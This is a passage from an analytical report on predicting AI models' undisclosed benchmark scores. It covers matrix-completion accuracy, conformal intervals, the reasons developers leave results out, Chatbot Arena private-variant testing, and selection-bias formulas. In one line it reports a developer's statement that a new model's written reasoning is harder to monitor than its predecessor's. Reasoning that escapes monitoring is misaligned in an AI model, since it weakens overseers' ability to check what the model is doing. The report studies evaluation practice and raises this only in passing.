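The 92.1% is less impressive than it looks, because many of these pairs probably consist of a strong model and a weak one, which almost any method would order correctly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't give the same figure for a simple method, such as ranking models by their average score.

BenchPress does much worse on pairs of models that are less than five points apart, getting about 56% of them right, which is little better than chance. This is a rough estimate because it treats the percentages, which are medians across evaluations, as overall rates. Leading models are often less than five points apart. For example, the six models in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra are all within 3.4 points of one another on GPQA Diamond.

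BenchPress does somewhat better at picking groups of good models. For the typical evaluation, its predicted top 10% contained 72.4% of the models actually in the top 10%, and its predicted top 30% contained 83.9% of those actually in the top 30%. A company could reasonably use the estimates to decide which models to test, but not to pick the best one.

### Models stronger than any earlier one

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests prediction when new models are better than all the models used for training. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with answers from at least 84 models on each. Each method predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions, using other models' answers to every question as training data.

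They first trained on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the rest. They then trained on the weakest half and predicted the strongest 30%. These are the average absolute errors for four of the methods:

| Method | Random split (points) | Stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 50 answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the 50 answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
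| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression and matrix completion beat the simple average when the new models resembled the old ones, but their errors were about three times as large as the simple average's when the new models were stronger. With 200 questions instead of 50, the regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the simple average's fell to 2.0.

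The last method in the table takes the average of the 50 answers and adjusts it if other models' results suggest that the sampled questions were unusually easy or hard. Even for stronger models, it beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although by a small margin.

This remedy requires real answers from the evaluation in question, so it isn't available for undisclosed results. Someone who estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's HLE score from other evaluations has no such answers. They also have no safe method to fall back on, because the average of Sol's scores on five other tests doesn't estimate its HLE score.

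The warning about stronger models applies to matrix completion across evaluations, but the errors may not grow as much. Zhang and colleagues left a gap of a fifth of the models between the two groups, and a new flagship is usually closer than that to its predecessors. In the test on 27 new models, BenchPress's error for GPT-5 was 14.0 points with one revealed score, the second-highest of any model. With five scores, it fell to 4.7, about the same as for the typical model. So a few scores from the new model may correct much of the error, though GPT-5 is only one case.

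### Evaluations that earlier models could not do

A few scores from the new model don't help if earlier models all scored close to zero on the evaluation of interest. An evaluation's loading measures how quickly scores rise as models improve, and a column of near-zero scores contains almost no information about this.

Suppose three earlier models have factor values of 1, 2 and 3. If the evaluation has a loading of 2, their logits might be −11, −9 and −7. If it has a loading of 0.5, they might be −8, −7.5 and −7. All of these logits correspond to scores below 0.1%, so the three models would very probably score zero on a 50-question test with either loading. A later model with a factor value of 7 would have a logit of 1 and score 73% if the loading is 2, but would have a logit of −5 and score less than 1% if the loading is 0.5.

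BenchPress scales its estimates by the spread of the earlier scores in the column. That spread is tiny here, so BenchPress would predict a score near zero whatever the correct loading was. Scores close to 100% cause a similar problem, because they don't show how much better one model is than another.

Hold-out tests can overstate how predictable an evaluation is when all its scores are close to zero, because any score hidden for the test is then very easy to guess. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that prediction errors were smaller on evaluations with tightly packed scores. The estimates may look accurate until the first model that can do the task appears. For example, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% two months later, even with the Standard harness. Differences in how the two were tested may explain part of that jump, but a forecaster with only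 the older scores would have had little reason to expect it.

### What makes a score predictable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations for why some scores are easier to predict than others. Eight passed a strict significance test on both error measures, even after correcting for the number of tests.

Predictions for an evaluation are more accurate when its scores are close together, many models have scores on it, and another evaluation correlates strongly with it. Predictions for a model are more accurate when it is a reasoning model, its scores are high, many of its scores are visible, another model has a very similar score profile, and the training data include recent models.

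Removing all evaluations on the same topic made no detectable difference. The predictions rely on scores that move together, and scores on different topics can do this too. Removing all models from the same developer also had no statistically significant effect, though it narrowly missed the cutoff on one of the two measures (p = 0.011, with a cutoff of 0.01). A developer's other models can still be informative. In Sol's case, Astra's low HLE score is one of the most useful pieces of evidence.

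Safety evaluations may be particularly hard to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best single predictor of each evaluation. The median correlation between an evaluation and its best predictor was 0.97, but the lowest was 0.62, for the only suite of safety tests in the matrix. One suite is limited evidence, but the average accuracy may not apply to the results a regulator cares about.

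### Estimating the reliability of each prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a small neural network to estimate how far off each prediction is likely to be. Some of its inputs measure how much BenchPress disagrees with 14 other predictors, including two versions of BenchPress with different penalties. The rest describe the available data, such as how many scores are visible for the model and for the evaluation. The network outputs a risk score, which is higher for less reliable predictions.

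The risk scores separate good predictions from bad ones. The median error was 1.83 points on the most trusted 20% of hidden cells, 2.51 on the most trusted 40% and 3.10 on the most trusted 60%.

These figures may be slightly optimistic. The network learned from 29 of the experiment's 30 splits and made predictions for the remaining one. But the splits come from ten reshuffles of the same scores, so a cell hidden in the remaining split was probably also hidden in some of the others. Unless the code removes those repeats, the network could have learned from errors on the same cell in other splits.

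More importantly, the prediction for an undisclosed result is unlikely to be among the most trusted 20%. Empty cells are concentrated in rows and columns with few scores, and a lack of data is one reason predictions are unreliable.

### Conformal intervals

A forecaster usually needs a range as well as a single estimate. Conformal prediction builds one from past errors without assuming they follow a particular distribution. For each hidden cell in the other splits, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divide the absolute error by the cell's risk score. They then multiply the 90th percentile of these ratios by the new cell's risk score to get the distance from the estimate to each end of a 90% interval.

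Suppose 90% of past errors were at most three times their risk scores. If a new cell has an estimate of 55 and a risk score of 4, the interval extends 3 × 4 = 12 points either way, from 43 to 67.

The actual intervals are wide:

| Intended coverage | Width using disagreement alone (points) | Width using disagreement and available data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| 90% | 27.4 | 27.0 |
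| 95% | 36.4 | 35.4 |

A typical 90% interval around an estimate of 55 for Sol's HLE score would run from about 41 to 69. That range includes the scores of Astra and all three Claude models in OpenAI's table, so it would add little to a guess that Sol's score is somewhere in the fifties. The widths in the second column are hardly better than those in the first, so knowing how much data supports a cell adds little once we know how much the predictors disagree.

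The intervals narrow as more scores in the column become visible. In the test on 23 well-reported evaluations, the median width of an 80% interval fell from 32.3 points with five visible scores to 23.0 with 20. The intervals contained the true score about 80% of the time at every step, even though Zeng and Papailiopoulos set the widths using only the other evaluations.

The method relies on exchangeability, which here means that the new cell comes from the same population as the cells used to set the interval's width. A model much stronger than all earlier ones breaks this assumption, as does an evaluation on which every earlier score was zero. Coverage is also an average, so 90% intervals could contain the true score 95% of the time for ordinary models but only 70% of the time for unusual ones.

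### All hidden scores are published scores

Every test in this section uses published scores, because a researcher can't check a prediction without the actual score. Even comparing the May estimates with the new results from August would cover only results that developers and testers had chosen to release.

If a developer publishes only its best results, a researcher can hide some of them and may find that BenchPress predicts them to within four points, but this test doesn't include the results the developer withheld. BenchPress could overestimate those by four points or by twenty without changing the measured accuracy. A 90% conformal interval has the same limitation, since it covers 90% of scores like those that developers publish.

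Researchers can account for some differences between published and unpublished scores. For example, if most missing scores belong to models with few published results, researchers can hide known scores from other models with few results and measure the prediction error on those. But this doesn't account for scores that a developer withheld because they were low.

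## Working out why a result was not published

How much to trust an estimate depends partly on why the score is missing. Outsiders can rarely prove the reason, but they can often judge which explanation is most likely from dates, neighbouring cells and public statements.

### What counts as a favourable result

A developer that publishes selectively prefers favourable results, which are high scores on most capability tests and low scores on tests of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra marks five alignment tests "lower is better", including one on which Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.2%. A collector should reverse such columns before fitting anything, because BenchPress's model offset raises a strong model's estimates on every evaluation, including those where a lower score is better. Selective publication is also easier to spot when higher always means better.

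Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to classify. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI advertises this score near the top of its post. But it also says Astra's cyber abilities meet the Critical threshold in its safety framework, and the released version refuses the more advanced cyber tasks. Another developer might prefer to publish a low score as evidence that its model is safe to release. Unless the developer's own materials show whether it would see a high score as favorable, the collector should mark the direction as unclear.

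It also matters whose model the score describes. On a version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws, OpenAI lists 39.0% for its new model, Astra, and 5.5% for the older Sol. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI did not conceal the problem, but a low score for the older model makes the new one look better. Low scores that a company publishes for its competitors' models have the same effect.

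Finally, a result is favourable only if it is better than readers would otherwise assume. Astra's score on HLE with tools would be excellent for a small model, but not for a flagship.

### Checks for one empty cell

A developer can't be blamed for leaving out an evaluation that didn't exist when it released the model, so comparing the dates of the two is a good first step. Because the newer version of ExploitBench uses flaws from June to August 2026, it couldn't have appeared in Sol's launch post in July, and OpenAI must have run it on Sol later.

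The collector should then look at the developer's other models. If the developer reported the evaluation for earlier models, it already had the software and knew that readers might look for the next score. A missing score is therefore more suspicious than it would be if the developer had never reported the evaluation. It still isn't strong evidence, because *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) compared three model families and found that the choice of evaluations can change from one release to the next, even within a family.

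Competitors' reports show whether readers would expect a score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes the benchmark tables from five recent releases, including those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, merges different spellings and yearly editions of the same test, and keeps the evaluations that appear in at least two tables. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) is stricter, and gives its top mark for standardisation only if scores on a common benchmark are reported for three of four frontier models. If an evaluation does not meet even the two-table threshold, its absence from a release means little.

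An outside score is even more useful because it can be compared with the estimate. If Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI finds a score far below the estimate, the developer had something to hide, but it probably didn't if the two agree. Collectors may have to search for these results, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

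The last check is whether anyone has withdrawn the evaluation as flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real Python projects, was a standard part of frontier releases until early 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting it. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set). If no model could solve these legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

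OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports Epoch's own runs of the test, also labels it "Flawed". So a blank in this column after February 2026 has a good innocent explanation.

A developer's reason for abandoning a benchmark can be sound and still serve its interests. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to the same post, the best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for the same 80.3% score for Claude Mythos 5, so a competitor was apparently in the lead when OpenAI retracted its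 recommendation. The flaws are well documented, with five engineers reviewing each suspect task, and OpenAI might have done the same if it had been ahead, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Here are the checks for two cells that are empty in OpenAI's launch posts:

| Check | GPT-5.6 Sol on HLE with tools | GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluation exist at release? | yes | yes, since August 2024 |
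| Has OpenAI reported it for other models? | yes, for Astra two months later | yes, until February 2026 |
| Do competitors report it? | yes, Anthropic does | yes, at least until the withdrawal |
| Does an outside body run it? | yes, Artificial Analysis runs HLE under its own protocol | yes, Epoch AI does |
| Has anyone withdrawn it as flawed? | no sign of this | yes, OpenAI |
| Likely reason for the gap | unknown | flawed test |

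For Sol, the checks rule out the test being too new and make a withdrawal unlikely. Saturation is also unlikely, because the best HLE score in OpenAI's table is only 65.0. The remaining explanations are cost, a technical problem, a preference for newer tests or a disappointing result.

### Reasons and the traces they leave

A single blank is compatible with many reasons, but the pattern of blanks around it can favour some of them:

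| Reason | Typical trace in the score matrix |
|---|---|
| Cost | The flagship has a score and the developer's smaller models do not |
| Saturation | Scores approach the maximum, then several developers stop reporting |
| Flawed test | Blanks begin soon after a public warning |
| Security | Blanks cover a whole topic, for strong and weak models alike |
| Timing | A later document fills the blank |
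| A competitor is ahead | Competitors have scores, and the estimate is below theirs |
| The model is worse than its predecessor | A blank follows an unbroken run of scores |
| The developer chose the best variant or setting | No blank, but a score above what the model's other results suggest |

Scores left out because a benchmark is saturated are especially easy to misread. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* finds that once a model family does very well on an evaluation, its developer tends to report that evaluation less often or not at all for later models. For example, OpenAI's table for Astra has no row for MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests. These missing scores would mostly be high, so treating every blank as a sign of failure would make the estimates worse. Such omissions can usually be inferred from the predecessors' published scores, so many of these cells are missing at random in the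 statistical sense.

Omissions made for security reasons are harder to identify than the table suggests, because developers differ in what they consider too sensitive to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in how they describe chemical and biological tests in recent model reports. It suggests that practical constraints may explain some of the omissions. A company that describes such a test briefly may be withholding hazardous details, or may not have thought that readers would want them.

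### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The last row of the table describes the best-documented form of selective publication in AI. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and rates models by which answers users vote for. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and worked out which companies were behind the unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing Meta's total to 43. A company could test many variants, release the best and leave the other ratings unpublished.

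Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their own company, Cohere. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated how much companies gain by testing many variants. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points from 10.

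LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. According to LMArena, the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of abilities and was unrelated to real Arena data. Its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes. LMArena also notes that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error. It says that any provider may test privately, that it has published its rules since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

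The two sides seem to be measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points is roughly what luck in the voting would produce if all 50 variants were equally good. Singh and colleagues also count real differences between variants. LMArena regards choosing the better variant as a legitimate use of the leaderboard. LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, but a company that could publish the higher rating would still benefit from that noise, at least until new votes arrived.

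Real differences between model variants matter in a score matrix, as well as luck. If Meta picks the variant that Arena voters like best, that variant's Arena rating can be accurate and still be a poor guide to its other scores. The rejected variants were never released, so they have no rows in the matrix and their missing scores don't appear as empty cells.

LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, it marks a model's score as preliminary if the votes predate the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. But LMArena still sends the results for unreleased models privately to the provider, which can also withdraw a model during testing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to LMArena's first response because it did not address the unpublished scores, which he considers a valuable signal of how well companies are doing.

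Hidden variants matter only if the published differences are statistically significant to begin with. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even assuming no variants had been tested in secret. One of the other three leads would stop being significant if the developer had picked the best of three or more private variants. Yang and Chen don't claim that any developer on this leaderboard did so.

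A developer can also choose among settings for a single model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers, using many prompts for each, and found that most of the published scores were higher than the median across prompts. This needn't be deliberate, because developers may just report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. OpenAI discloses a similar choice under its Astra table, where it notes that each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort.

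### What audits and re-runs show

Outsiders often have little to check a model's published scores against. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only eight included results from rerunning the competing models under a common setup, 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Disclosure may also be getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, as cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026).

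These figures measure how much companies disclose, not whether they are more likely to withhold bad results. A company that published only a random half of what it used to publish would score lower on a transparency index, even though it was not favoring good results.

Independent re-runs are closer to a direct test, but the evidence is mixed. *GardenBench* (2026) cites cases in which outside researchers got lower scores than the developers had reported. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reports reproducing OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 results. CAIS used OpenAI's own Codex software, so the match shows that the result was repeatable, but not that every reasonable setup would give the same one. Because scores can depend on the setup, a lower score from an outsider is also ambiguous. The developer may have picked a flattering setting,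 or the outsider may not have known how to get the best out of the model.

The most direct statistical test found little sign of selective reporting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind Epoch AI's capability index, compared benchmarks on which a frontier developer had published its own model's score at least once with all the others. If developers mostly reported benchmarks on which their models did well, those models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was only 0.12 units on the index's capability scale and was not statistically significant.

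This is good evidence against a large, general bias towards flattering benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about single cells, because a single published score from any company put a benchmark in the reported group. Suppose four companies publish their scores on a test and a fifth hides a bad one. The test still counts as reported, and if an independent tester supplies the fifth company's score, that low score makes the reported group look less flattering.

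### Results on which the publisher trails

Developers do publish unflattering results. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, 27 of the 40 rows include a score for at least one competitor's model, and Astra trails on five of those. The largest gap is on HLE with tools, where Astra scores 57.2%, 7.8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Astra scores 61.2, 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1's 65.7. The other three gaps, all on coding evaluations, are 1.1 points or less. In the launch post, OpenAI also writes that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. That result isn't in the table, so a collector who copies only tables would miss it.

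These admissions show that OpenAI doesn't hide every bad result. But two of the five rows are indexes that Artificial Analysis publishes itself, so leaving them out would have hidden nothing. We also can't tell from the five rows whether OpenAI dropped a sixth on which Astra did much worse.

### Whether silence is bad news

One economic argument implies that companies should publish even mediocre results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller who can prove a product's quality may gain nothing by keeping quiet. Suppose readers think an undisclosed score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If every developer stays silent, readers assume the average, 50, so anyone with a score above 50 does better by publishing. Once those developers publish, readers know the remaining scores are 50 or less and assume 25, so anyone above 25 does better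 by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 would stay silent, and readers correctly assume that an undisclosed score is 0.

The argument would explain why OpenAI published Astra's HLE score. Competitors report their scores on the exam and outsiders can run it, so if OpenAI had left out Astra's score, readers might have assumed it was lower than 57.2.

But the argument holds only if publishing a result takes little effort and does little harm. Adding a finished score to a table takes almost no effort, but it can do serious harm if the details would help attackers. Readers also have to be able to trust the score. They can rerun a public test on a public model, but not a company's internal test, and a developer can often raise a score by choosing another prompt or harness. It must also be clear whether a higher score is better, which it isn't for many tests of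 dangerous capabilities.

The condition that fails most often is that readers know the result exists. On Chatbot Arena, they usually can't know that a company tested a variant and rejected it. On an ordinary benchmark, the developer may never have run the test, so readers can't tell a developer withholding a bad score from one with no score.

How much this matters can be worked out in the same example. Let q be the chance that the developer has the result, and suppose it publishes every score above a cutoff t. Silence then comes either from developers with no result, whose models would average 50, or from developers with results below t, which average t/2. The readers' estimate after silence is

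[(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × t/100]

A developer whose score is exactly t gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. Solving for t gives:

| Chance that the developer has the result | Readers' estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 |
| 50% | 41.4 |
| 90% | 24.0 |
| 100% | 0 |

A missing result is therefore weak evidence unless readers are fairly sure that the developer ran the test. The checks on dates, earlier models and competitors mainly help readers estimate how likely that is.

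If Sol's missing HLE score is equally likely to be anywhere from 41 to 69, the estimate is 55 before considering OpenAI's silence. The silence lowers it to about 53 if there was a 50% chance that OpenAI had a score when it launched Sol, and to about 48 if the chance was 90%. Both of these lower estimates assume that OpenAI would have published any score higher than readers would guess without it. That is doubtful, because OpenAI may simply have preferred to fill its launch post with newer tests.

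## How selective publication biases the estimates

An empty cell can suggest that a result was poor. Selective publication also biases the estimate of the missing score, because every method bases that estimate on scores that developers chose to publish. The size of the bias depends on which part of a score influences their choice.

### The explained part and the deviation

Any score is the sum of an explained part and a deviation. The explained part is the score that the model's factor values and the evaluation's loadings would give if we knew them exactly. If the explained part is 70 on a coding test and the model scores 74, the deviation is +4. This deviation may come from a skill that the factors don't capture, a test setup that favors the model, or luck.

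Suppose a developer reports scores on a mathematics contest only for its large models. The small models' missing scores would be low, but their other scores already show that they are weak. Among models with the same factor values, the published and missing scores both average what the factors predict, so a method that estimates the factors correctly should not systematically overestimate the missing scores.

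Selection is harmful when it depends on the deviation, which is the part of a score that the factors can't predict. If a model's factors imply a score of 70, and the developer would publish a 74 but withhold a 66, the matrix contains only the higher scores for such models. The withheld scores can't be inferred from the other columns.

### A five-point example

Suppose deviations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers publish a result only when its deviation is positive. Half of the results are then published, with an average deviation of 5 × √(2/π) ≈ +4.0 points, while the unpublished half average −4.0.

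A predictor fitted to the published cells learns what a typical published result looks like. Where the factors imply 70, it predicts 74, but the undisclosed results average 66. It therefore overshoots them by 8.0 points on average. Here is how it performs on both kinds of cell, assuming that it knows the factor values and loadings exactly:

| | Published cells | Undisclosed cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (points) | 0 | +8.0 |
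| Root mean square error (points) | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Median absolute error (points) | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Share of scores inside a 90% interval | 90% | 4% |

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error. A hold-out test can measure only the first column, so it shows no bias and an error of 3.0. If developers published everything, a perfect predictor of the explained part would have an error of 5.0. Selection makes the method look more accurate because the published results vary less than the full set.

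The interval performs worst. It was calibrated on published scores and runs from 69.8 to 78.2, but nearly all the withheld results are below 69.8.

Comparing several prediction methods doesn't expose the bias from selective publication. In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) trained groups of neural networks on simulated data in which the chance of seeing a case was correlated with its deviation. When that correlation was 0.9, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 64.4% in the region with the fewest visible cases. All the networks in a group converged on the same wrong answer, so their predictions differed little. BenchPress's risk score relies partly on disagreement between predictors trained on the same published scores, so it probably wouldn't flag this bias.

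The example treats every empty cell as a withheld result, but many evaluations were never run. Suppose nobody runs 50 of 100 possible evaluations, for reasons unrelated to the scores. Developers run the other 50, publish the 25 results with positive deviations, and withhold the rest. The predictor then overestimates the withheld results by 8.0 points and the scores on evaluations nobody ran by 4.0, which averages 5.3 over all 75 empty cells. So selective publication biases the estimates even for evaluations that no developer has run.

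### Partial selection

Developers also consider cost, space and security, so the deviation is at most one influence on what they publish. Econometricians have a standard model for this, which James Heckman introduced in 1979 and Howe's simulations use. Each result has an inclination to be published, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The developer publishes the result if the inclination is above some cutoff. The average published deviation then exceeds the average unpublished one by

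gap = r × σ × φ(a) / (p(1 − p))

- p is the share of results that developers publish.
- a is the normal quantile of p, which means that a standard normal variable is below a with probability p. It is 0 when p is 50% and 0.84 when p is 80%.
- φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, or e^(−a²/2)/√(2π).
- σ is the standard deviation of all deviations, published or not.
- r is the correlation between the deviation and the inclination to publish. It is 1 if only the deviation matters and 0 if the two are unrelated.

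The formula follows from the average deviation among selected cases, which Howe gives as r × σ × φ(a)/p. Deviations average zero over all results, so the unpublished ones average −r × σ × φ(a)/(1 − p). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the gap. In the five-point example, σ is 5, p is 0.5, a is 0, φ(a) is 0.399 and r is 1, so the gap is 5 × 0.399/0.25 = 8.0, as before.

Here are some other cases, all with σ at 5 points:

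| Share published | Average published deviation, r = 1 | Average unpublished deviation, r = 1 | Gap, r = 1 | Gap, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7.0 | −1.7 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | +4.0 | −4.0 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 80% | +1.7 | −7.0 | 8.7 | 2.6 |

The share of results published has little effect on the gap between published and withheld results, but it affects which of the two groups is unusual. When developers publish only a fifth of their results, those results are exceptionally good and the rest are fairly ordinary. When they publish four fifths, the published average is close to the average of all results, but the few they withhold are very bad. A developer known for publishing most of its results can therefore still have undisclosed scores far below the estimates.

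The gap is proportional to r, so weak selection does much less harm, but it is also harder to notice. With r at 0.3 and half the results published, the published deviations have a standard deviation of 4.9 points instead of 5.0, a difference too small to detect in real data. σ is also uncertain, because a hold-out error comes only from published cells and can be smaller than the true spread, as it was in the example.

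Howe tried to estimate r from Papers with Code, a collection of results from machine-learning papers. In 8 of 13 attempts the estimate went to +1 or −1, the limits for a correlation, which suggests that the data couldn't determine it. The other estimates included 0.87 for one pair of image tests and −0.90 for machine translation. These estimates don't settle whether AI developers select on deviations at all, which the evidence on missing results also left uncertain.

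For tests of dangerous capabilities, r could be negative. If a developer prefers to publish low scores because they make a model look safe, the same formula gives estimates that are too low, so the undisclosed results would be more worrying than predicted.

### Selection on general ability

Selection on general ability is milder, but it still causes trouble. One reason is that developers see only the whole score and can't separate ability from the deviation. Suppose they publish any score above 70, perhaps because a competitor scored 70, and deviations again have a standard deviation of 5:

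| Score that the factors imply | Chance of publication | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 16% | 72.6 |
| 70 | 50% | 74.0 |
| 80 | 98% | 80.3 |

The strongest model passes the cutoff almost every time, so its published scores are nearly unbiased. The weakest model's scores are published only when they are unusually good. The true scores of these two models are 15 points apart, but their published scores are only 7.7 points apart on average. A method fitted to the published scores would give the evaluation too small a loading and would greatly overestimate the undisclosed scores of weak models.

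Even when publication depends only on a model's ability, with no cutoff on the score, some evaluations have few results for weak models. The models with published results then cover a narrow range of ability, which makes it hard to estimate how fast scores rise as models improve. Two evaluations can look strongly correlated just because the strongest model leads on both, as with GDPval and WideSearch, and the method may rely on a relationship that doesn't hold for other models.

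These scores are missing at random in the statistical sense, so a method could avoid the bias by making full use of the observed scores. BenchPress does this only partly, because it starts from plain averages.

### How the bias passes through BenchPress

BenchPress standardises each column, fits an offset and a two-factor residual, then restores the column's average and spread. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below leave out the logits and give every column a standard deviation of 15 points.

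Suppose all developers publish their scores on one evaluation only when the deviation is positive, and the column average is therefore 4.0 points too high. Standardising removes this excess from the values that BenchPress fits, so it does not appear in the offsets or the residual. BenchPress then adds the average back, which raises every estimate in the column by 4.0 points.

If only one developer is selective, but on every evaluation, and its models account for a fifth of the scores in each column, they raise each column average by 0.8 points. Its published scores are still 3.2 points too high relative to those averages. In BenchPress, this excess raises the models' offsets, as general strength would, and so raises the estimates of all their missing scores. Together, the column average and the offset make these estimates 4.0 points too high. The withheld results are 4.0 points below the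 explained part, so the estimates again exceed them by 8.0 points.

Estimates for competitors that publish everything are about right. Their offsets are 0.8 points too low because they are measured against inflated averages, but adding the average back cancels the error. On an evaluation for which the selective developer publishes nothing, the average is not inflated, so the estimates are 3.2 points too high for its models and 0.8 points too low for its competitors' models. The offset also grows with the spread of scores on the evaluation, so the 3.2-point overestimate would become 6.4 points if the standard deviation were 30 points.

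The residual term can limit the bias to one topic but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has five coding scores, each 4 points too high because the developer withheld the poor ones, and five unselected scores on other topics. The offset averages the excess over all ten scores, so it is 2 points too high and leaves residuals of +2 on coding and −2 elsewhere. If one factor separates coding from other topics, the residual term can correct the estimates on the other topics. But it also raises the coding estimates to the full 4 points above the explained part, because BenchPress treats the effect of selective reporting as real coding ability.

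### Strong models on hard new evaluations

Plain averages can also make strong models look worse than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers often report newer models on different evaluations from older models. Hard new evaluations therefore tend to have scores mainly from strong models, and a strong model looks average compared with other strong models.

A strong model might have scores on 15 older evaluations and 15 new ones. It is one standard deviation above average on the older ones, which weak models have also taken, but average on the new ones, because all the other models with scores there are just as strong. Its offset is the mean of all 30 standardised scores, 0.5. If BenchPress used only the offset, its estimates for this model would be half a standard deviation too low on other older evaluations and half a standard deviation too high on other new ones. With a standard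 deviation of 15 points on the older evaluations and 6 on the new ones, where scores are closer together, the errors would be 7.5 and 3 points.

After BenchPress subtracts the offset, the model has residuals of +0.5 on the older evaluations and −0.5 on the new ones. If other strong models show the same pattern, one factor can have a loading of 1 on the older evaluations and −1 on the new ones. The penalised fit then gives this model a factor value of 15/(30 + 0.1) = 0.498, so the residual term removes nearly all of the error.

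This repair uses one of the two factors, which leaves only one for real differences between models, such as coding skill. It may account for some of the improvement Zeng and Papailiopoulos saw when they added the two factors to the offsets. It may also partly explain why the weaker factor in their matrix has several recent evaluations at one end.

The residual term can't correct the estimates for weak models that have no scores on the new evaluations. Suppose a model is one standard deviation below average on every older evaluation. Its offset is −1, which leaves no residuals to fit. BenchPress therefore places it one standard deviation, or 6 points, below the strong models' average on a new evaluation. But on the older evaluations it trails the strong models by two standard deviations, or 30 points. If the new evaluation separates the two groups equally well, the estimate is 24 points too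 high. To correct this, BenchPress would need scores from some weak models on the new evaluation.

### Choosing the best of several runs

A published score can be too high even if the developer leaves no evaluation out. If the developer runs a test several times and publishes the best score, the filled cell in the matrix is biased, because that score is usually higher than a single new run would give.

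For normally distributed runs, the expected excess depends only on the number of runs and their standard deviation. The table uses standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, the range that Zeng and Papailiopoulos give for differences between repeated runs:

| Runs | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Excess with a standard deviation of 1 point | Excess with a standard deviation of 3 points |
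|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

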